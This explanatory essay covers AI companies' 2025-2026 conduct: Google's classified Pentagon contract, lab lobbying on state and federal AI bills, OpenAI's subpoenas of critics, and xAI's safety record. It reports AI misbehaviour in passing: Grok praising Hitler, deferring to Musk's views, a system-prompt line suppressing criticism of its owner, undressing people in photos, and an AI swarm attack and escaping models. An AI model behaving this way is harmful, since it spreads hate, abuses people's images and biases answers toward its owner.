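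Some recent evidence also supported them. On 11 February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, but Google told the government that it lacked resources. If so, Google gave up a possible prize on principle and did not say so. That would be unusual, because companies generally have more reason to present a commercial decision as an ethical one.

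### "Any lawful government purpose"

In late April, about 600 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The signatories argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses. This demand went beyond what the 2018 principles had promised. Turner thought a complete refusal was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having none.

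Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that the news broke hours after the employees published their letter. Turner learnt of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat, and says that Google never announced it to staff.

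Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) describes the terms, which The Information obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

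*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that the words "should not" do not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gives at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance. He also reads the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. But he cautions that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances.

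The clause on filters goes beyond the deference to government that Altman has described. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety software, whereas Google has agreed to help change its own on request. Google has not defended this as a matter of democratic principle. A spokesperson told Reuters that providing "API access to our commercial models", on standard industry terms, was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The spokesperson added that Google still supports the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

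Turner doubts that Google can see how the Pentagon uses its models, even though Google describes the arrangement as API access, which usually lets a supplier see what its customers ask for. He guesses that Google installs servers inside secure military data centres with no connection back to the company, because no commander would send it classified plans. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, told the BBC that Google "seems to have limited visibility" into how the military uses its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Neither man has claimed to have seen the installation, but classified systems are normally isolated from commercial networks.

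Anthropic couldn't see the military's work either, but its contract prohibited two uses, so the Pentagon would have breached the contract by ignoring them, even in secret. Google also can't apply its revised principles to work it can't see. Google promises to proceed only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but under this contract it has to make that judgement once, for every lawful use the Pentagon may think of later.

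Nobody has shown that Google's models select targets for the American military. A Google researcher who opposes the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because the same terms could apply to much more capable models.

### Why protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026

Contract size is a poor explanation for Google's change in position on military work. Maven was reportedly worth $9 million, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Google and other AI labs were worth up to $200 million each. Google could easily have done without either sum. In 2018 it had also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, worth fifty times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement.

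Competitors' willingness to do military work explains less of Google's change in position than its defenders suggest. Over 100 companies attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018), and a protest letter in spring 2018 noted that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts. Google knew in 2018 that others would take the work, and gave it up anyway. But by April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted almost exactly the terms Google was offered, so Google could call them standard. *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Google as saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Turner argues that these terms became standard partly because Google accepted them.

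Government pressure had changed much more. Google lost some of the Pentagon's trust by leaving Maven, but nobody threatened the rest of its business. In 2026, the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same demand. Hegseth's memo of 9 January gave AI contractors 180 days to accept the new terms. In 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, already suspected that the company feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information.

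The earlier protest may also have made the later one harder to win. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the court brief that Dean and others signed added to their doubts. Google therefore had to convince the Pentagon that it would not let its staff overrule a contract again, and any concession to the petition would have suggested that it might.

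Employees had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry and that some companies hoped AI would replace engineers. She said Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. The April 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract.

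A few researchers probably still had a great deal of power, because rival labs compete fiercely for them. Turner focused on Dean, who he thought might have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He infers from the weakness of the contract that Dean never made that threat. He may be right, but Google could also have signed despite it.

Of these explanations, government pressure seems the strongest, followed closely by the employees' weaker position. Pressure can explain why Google signed, but not why its terms were even looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI had obtained better wording on surveillance after its customers complained loudly. Google faced much less public anger and may have seen no need to ask for such wording. The threats of 2026 also cannot explain why Google had removed its promise a year earlier.

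Employee discontent may later have contributed to leadership changes and product delays at Google. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left the company the same day. The change followed "a groundswell of pushback" from DeepMind employees and the loss of several leading researchers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Some sources told Axios that low morale was one reason the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, but Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) emphasises problems with the work itself. Dean said that leaving a public company gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, and he has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

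### A union bid and three resignations

In May 2026, DeepMind's UK staff began a campaign for union recognition. Fortune (2026) reported that, if they succeeded, theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. They are working with the Communication Workers Union. They want an ethics body and the right to refuse work they object to, and have raised the possibility of research strikes.

A union could make objecting less risky for individuals and would be harder to ignore than a petition, but it might still not get a say in Google's choice of customers. An employer compelled by British law to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would get an ethics body or a right to refuse only if Google agreed. The staff would have more influence if they stopped work, but they had not done so by late October. Sofia Liguori, one of the organisers, said "We should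 have gone on strike this year", HR NEWS reported in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

By then three of the contract's best-known opponents had resigned. Turner left on 9 June without another job, saying he could no longer bring himself to work. Kirsch resigned in early October. He said that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and that current models were not robust enough for them, according to Financial Express.

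Liguori resigned later that month after three years at DeepMind, where she had used AI to route electricity through power grids. She objected to both the Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. Because she had both objections, her resignation is weaker evidence about the April contract than Turner's. She accused Google of complicity in genocide. Israel strongly rejects the charge, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. She told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation", though her own contract forbade her to criticise Google.

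Google told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract for compliance with its AI principles and acceptable use policies. It also said that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it prohibits retaliation. Turner's case partly supports this, since he lobbied executives for months and kept his job until he chose to leave. But nobody with authority answered his proposal, and his objections had no visible effect on the terms.

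Another DeepMind employee, who stayed anonymous, warned of a "changing of the guard", in which new researchers replace those who oppose military work. Resignations could change Google's culture this way even if nobody punishes dissent. Employees who leave on principle are no longer there to sign the next petition, and recruits who join after April 2026 know what kind of contracts the company accepts.

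Google also decided in 2026 to move its AI responsibility team, of about 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that critics fear the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move could help in one way, because a team outside DeepMind does not answer to the managers who have to release Gemini on time. But people who assess risks need to see models early and talk to the engineers building them, which is usually easier from inside the same organisation. Global affairs also has an interest in good relations with governments, and after April 2026 some of the hardest questions for a responsibility team are about how a government uses Google's models.

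## What the labs told the public and what they asked of lawmakers

Global affairs departments at Google and other companies also handle lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic in particular have told the public for years that governments should regulate AI, and since 2023 lawmakers have given them many specific bills to support or oppose.

A company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, for example because it is badly written. Telling legislators about its objections is ordinary lobbying, which democracies allow, and so is asking for terms that suit the company. It is different if a company asks lawmakers for something it has publicly said they should not do, or makes it harder for others to take part in the debate.

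### The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had been less keen on strict rules in the European Union, which was writing its AI Act. In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had given European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. OpenAI said it had commented at the officials' request. The final Act largely took this approach, with separate duties for general-purpose models and extra testing for the most powerful ones.

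The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman wanted licences only for models above a certain capability level, and GPT-3 was well below it. But the public heard the request for regulation immediately and learnt of the request for lighter regulation only because a journalist obtained the paper.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with their new duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

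California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and answer in court if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill threatened California's lead in AI and that such rules should come from Congress. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Congress was nowhere near passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules for the time being. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI.

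Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047, including much narrower powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Two former OpenAI researchers, one of them Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. Anthropic's record on the bill is only somewhat better, because it helped to weaken the bill and then gave it half-hearted support.

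### SB 53 and the freeze on state laws

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead of liability. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company preferred a federal law but thought SB 53 could be a good basis for one. Anthropic also argued that without the law, labs would be increasingly tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

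Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required little change from it and obliged its competitors to do the same. This gave Anthropic a commercial advantage, but that doesn't make the argument for the bill wrong. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

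The federal government was meanwhile considering whether states should be allowed to make such laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption, under which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. In a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, described in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei urged lawmakers to write transparency rules instead. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

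Opposing the freeze was riskier for Anthropic than endorsing SB 53, because it set the company against the president's bill. That October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and California in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to WIRED, OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. It would have shielded developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. This is a strange bill for a company to support while warning the public about catastrophic risk, though OpenAI could argue that clear duties are better than unpredictable lawsuits. Illinois's frontier AI law is a different measure, SB 315.

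The Massachusetts Senate passed a safety bill that Anthropic supported. OpenAI's policy executives wrote to lawmakers to object to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The bill then went to a committee of both chambers.

Newsom convened a panel of experts in September 2026 to propose further safety requirements for California. Anthropic wrote to him on 15 October that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a "serious risk". CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic also opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" for entire models. It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Shutting down a whole model cuts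 off every customer, but disabling agents one at a time might be too slow against a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Mandatory rules and a voluntary accord

On 9 September 2026, less than two months after taking responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It had long said it preferred federal law to state law, but the call for mandatory rules was a real change. In 2025 it had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption of state law.

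Congress was already discussing several bills. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Senators were debating whether to let the government block unsafe models, with companies free to challenge the decision in court. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. A safety group had complained that their discussion draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress left for its pre-election break without passing either bill.

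Trump preferred self-regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Amodei welcomed it but argued that voluntary pledges are not enough, because a single company that backs out can put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Seven months before the signing, Anthropic had itself backed out of its promise to pause.

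### The bill Anthropic wrote

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for a federal law, the Advanced AI Framework. The law would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only to companies with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These companies would have to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to global revenue.

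A Reuters story in the Miami Herald noted that Trump was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic answered that Congress should override them only by passing a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes the company as saying that otherwise "states should retain full authority to legislate".

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to a few congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

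Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the threshold came directly from California law and that it might be time to reconsider it. The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must plan for and report. The draft instead used them to limit when the government may use emergency powers, where a high threshold does more harm.

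The word "imminent" may matter even more than the figures. In June Anthropic had written only of a "significant" risk. A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone can show that an attack is imminent, and by then it may be too late to block the model.

thezvi objects that an incident like the Hugging Face breach would not meet the threshold, although any reasonable person would want the company to report it. He is right that the government could not have blocked a model because of that breach alone. On reporting, however, Cimino said the draft does require companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

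### A judge's permission

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model even if it met the threshold, and no other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

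Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

Cimino compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, and said such a substantial power needs safeguards against abuse. thezvi answered that workplace safety law lets officials get an emergency order before the employer has been heard, and that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

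After the Pentagon ban, Anthropic has strong reasons to want a judge involved. A June government order restricting foreign access to its newest models also led to a suspension of nearly three weeks before the Commerce Department lifted it. Asking for a court's approval is consistent with Anthropic's support for regulation, but Anthropic could ask for that without also asking for a strict test of imminence and a one-sided list of harms.

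### Which state powers the draft would override

The draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risks, independent evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still legislate on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and injured people could still sue under state common law.

The FRONTIER Act also overrides state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI and asking courts to bar it from further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's draft might have prevented such orders.

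Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, called federal preemption of state AI laws an "anti-democracy provision". This is too strong, since voters elect Congress too. Cimino noted that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety, and companies operating nationwide have a reasonable interest in a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued for a single standard at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), saying that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year limit on state action, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

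Bores's criticism was better supported when he compared the draft with Anthropic's June framework. Under the framework, governments and industry would set standards for independent evaluators. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk they found to Commerce within 72 hours, but a lab could choose an evaluator that was unlikely to find one.

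The draft therefore failed the condition Anthropic set for preemption in June, that the federal law be at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to put into legal language. That would excuse leaving out the newest ideas, but not the standards for evaluators, which date from June. If those standards were not ready, Anthropic's own condition required it to leave out preemption as well.

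### A "pretty reasonable" bill

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said that Anthropic deserved some credit, because no other frontier lab had proposed as much. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and much less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He added that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit those powers, because they are the easiest for a president who dislikes a particular AI company to abuse.

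He also found improvements, as evaluators would work with a lab continuously and have better access to information. Hashim, an otherwise severe critic, praised the provisions on company security, escaping models and automated AI research. Bullock criticised the lack of licences for evaluators, which he expected to make them compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted Bullock's comments in full and concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone.

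Most of the draft was ordinary lobbying by a company that had reason to fear the executive branch, but the preemption clauses contradicted a public commitment made only four months earlier. The contradiction is less serious in an early discussion draft than it would have been in a final bill, but a private draft also shows what a company will accept when it doesn't expect the public to read it.

### What followed the leak

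Within days Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also promised work on "evaluator shopping", stricter incident reporting and ways for the government to adjust the pace of AI development. In the letter to Newsom, Anthropic had just argued against one way of regulating shutdowns. Anthropic can accept that a state has a power and still ask it not to use it without contradicting itself, but California officials will probably hear both messages.

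*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts from 5 November 2026, still described the draft as an early, private text and one of several competing proposals.

Amodei's essay of 30 November went well beyond a correction, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also says that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the mandatory tests, which addresses Bullock's main complaint about evaluators. The government could block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Amodei calls this an early outline, so the next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulate will be better evidence of the company's position.

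Politics had also changed since October. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January and have mostly resisted preemption. thezvi had suspected Anthropic of trying to pass a weak bill before the old Congress left. Anthropic may have listened to its critics or simply adapted to the new majority, and the timing fits both explanations.

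Some lawmakers think the proposal falls far short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar answered that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that these would give American labs more room to slow down. They would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

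### Money for lobbying and elections

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also spent at least $90,000 over a year promoting policies favourable to data centres in California. These policies have little to do with its safety mission, but a company that needs computing power would be expected to support them.

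The companies and their leaders also put money into elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political committee founded in 2025 that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm campaign but later withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report quoted by thezvi.

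All of this is lawful, and no company had promised to stay out of elections. Anthropic's donation is consistent with what it says about regulation, though it also buys influence over the rules the company will have to follow. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not formally OpenAI's. Still, he is one of the company's most senior leaders, and while OpenAI was telling the public that it wanted regulation, he helped fund a campaign against a legislator for writing a safety law. OpenAI can say that it wants national rules rather than state ones. That defence became more convincing in September 2026, when it asked for mandatory national rules.

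### The subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of its critics in 2025 is harder to excuse. As part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. One evening in August, while the California legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with one at his home. Calvin, whose group Encode supported the bill, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of the journalists and congressional offices he had talked to about its restructuring.

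Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that took his side. This was a fair question in a lawsuit by a competitor, and Encode should have expected some scrutiny when it entered the case. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether the company had broken its promises to Musk. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

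Josh Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. His remark is evidence that an employee could object in public, but also that he considered it risky.

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that people should "democratically decide" the limits of AI systems. Lobbying against SB 53 would have been compatible with that, since legislators could weigh OpenAI's arguments against Encode's. But demanding a small group's correspondence with those legislators during the debate makes it more expensive and more frightening for the other side to be heard. A non-profit with a handful of staff can't pay lawyers to handle such demands as easily as OpenAI can.

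## Safety commitments at xAI and Meta

OpenAI's critics could compare its subpoenas with its own statements about democracy. Critics of xAI and Meta have fewer statements to hold the companies to, because neither made caution as central to its identity as OpenAI or Anthropic did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, however, both joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists both among the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

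### What Musk and Zuckerberg say

Elon Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014. But when he launched xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he had partly reconciled himself to the chance that AI would turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He promotes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". According to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025), Grok has fewer guardrails than some competitors and offers an "Unhinged Mode".

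xAI is unusually open about one thing, Grok's system prompts, which are the standing instructions the company gives the model. In February 2025 users noticed a new line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, said that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, that Musk had not been involved, and that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since outsiders could not have found the line if xAI had kept its prompts secret. But somebody at xAI had been able to change what Grok told the public about its owner, apparently without anyone checking.

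Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has talked more about openness and speed than about danger. In his 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he argued for releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In September 2025 he said on a podcast that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that he thought moving too slowly was the greater risk.

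### Grok 4 and "MechaHitler"

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. Financial Express reports in *Is Grok unsafe?* that the company apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced" and blamed "deprecated code".

Devin Kim, an engineer who was studying Grok's biases at the time, later gave another explanation in a lawsuit. He says Musk wanted a model that rejected anything "woke", and that xAI gave Grok clumsy instructions to counter a suspected bias instead of fixing the bias. Both explanations could be true if the old code contained those instructions.

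Grok 4 had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI explained both faults publicly, changed the prompts and posted the changes online. It was frank about the causes after users had found the problems, as OpenAI had been with its sycophantic update that spring.

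xAI was much less open about its safety tests. It released Grok 4 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, although in Seoul it had promised transparency about risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that OpenAI and Google had also published some system cards late. xAI, however, did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would appear.

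Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he was right that outsiders could not tell whether the tests called for more safeguards. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

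### A framework with numbers, then without them

xAI released its first full safety framework on the same day as the card. It had published a draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed the deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, as reported by Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

In the August framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonest answers also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

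Anyone with the results could check whether a model meets these limits, whereas OpenAI defines its thresholds in words. But the limit on dishonesty is very loose, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 such tests would pass. xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks identified using a benchmark. Its example was a model with hacking skills that xAI would give only to trusted defenders, but the clause is not limited to such cases.

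Under the framework, public use serves as a kind of safety test. xAI argued that it can spot and fix problems quickly because Grok answers people openly on X. This approach is similar to OpenAI's iterative deployment. It worked in July in the sense that users noticed the fault at once, but it requires members of the public to see or suffer the harm first.

xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits when it revised the framework in December to comply with California's SB 53. The version of 30 June 2026 was very different. xAI (2026) now promises to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. It added the risk of harmful manipulation, and it treats cyberattacks much more seriously than before. But the two numerical limits and the names of the benchmarks are gone.

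The new version of xAI's framework covers more dangers and is harder for the company to violate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the old numerical limits would have given the state's attorney general something definite to enforce. xAI may have had better reasons for removing them than avoiding enforcement, such as the weakness of the tests. Much of the new text follows the EU's code of practice, which uses similar language about acceptable risk. But outsiders can no longer compare a test score with a stated limit and have to rely on xAI's judgement.

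### The dismissal of Devin Kim

The August framework also promised that employees could report breaches anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". Less than four weeks later, xAI dismissed Kim. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed that June by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives his side, which no court has tested. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which had since bought xAI, had commented when Financial Express reported on the case.

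Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He says he chose it over competitors largely because of its declared commitment to safety. From December 2024 he complained that safety work had too few resources and that Grok might help people build bombs or biological weapons. His manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by EU law, until Musk intervened.

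On Friday 12 September 2025 Kim briefed Musk on his study of Grok's biases, which he planned to present to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk that night but got no reply. He says most of the safety team later left.

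The timing supports Kim's claim of retaliation, but he is seeking damages, and he also alleges that xAI wanted to stop him from receiving shares. If that was the motive, the dismissal would be weaker evidence about safety at xAI. Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba led the company's research and safety efforts, so if Kim is right, the executive responsible for safety thought it was pointless.

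### Sexualised images and a "dead org"

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs and posted the results on X. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, a TechCrunch report, puts the number of sexualised images at more than 1 million. xAI had been warned in May 2025, when Çelebi said that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women on request.

Musk said that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In January 2026 X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still sometimes did this, even when they told it that the person had not consented. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and French police searched X's offices in Paris.

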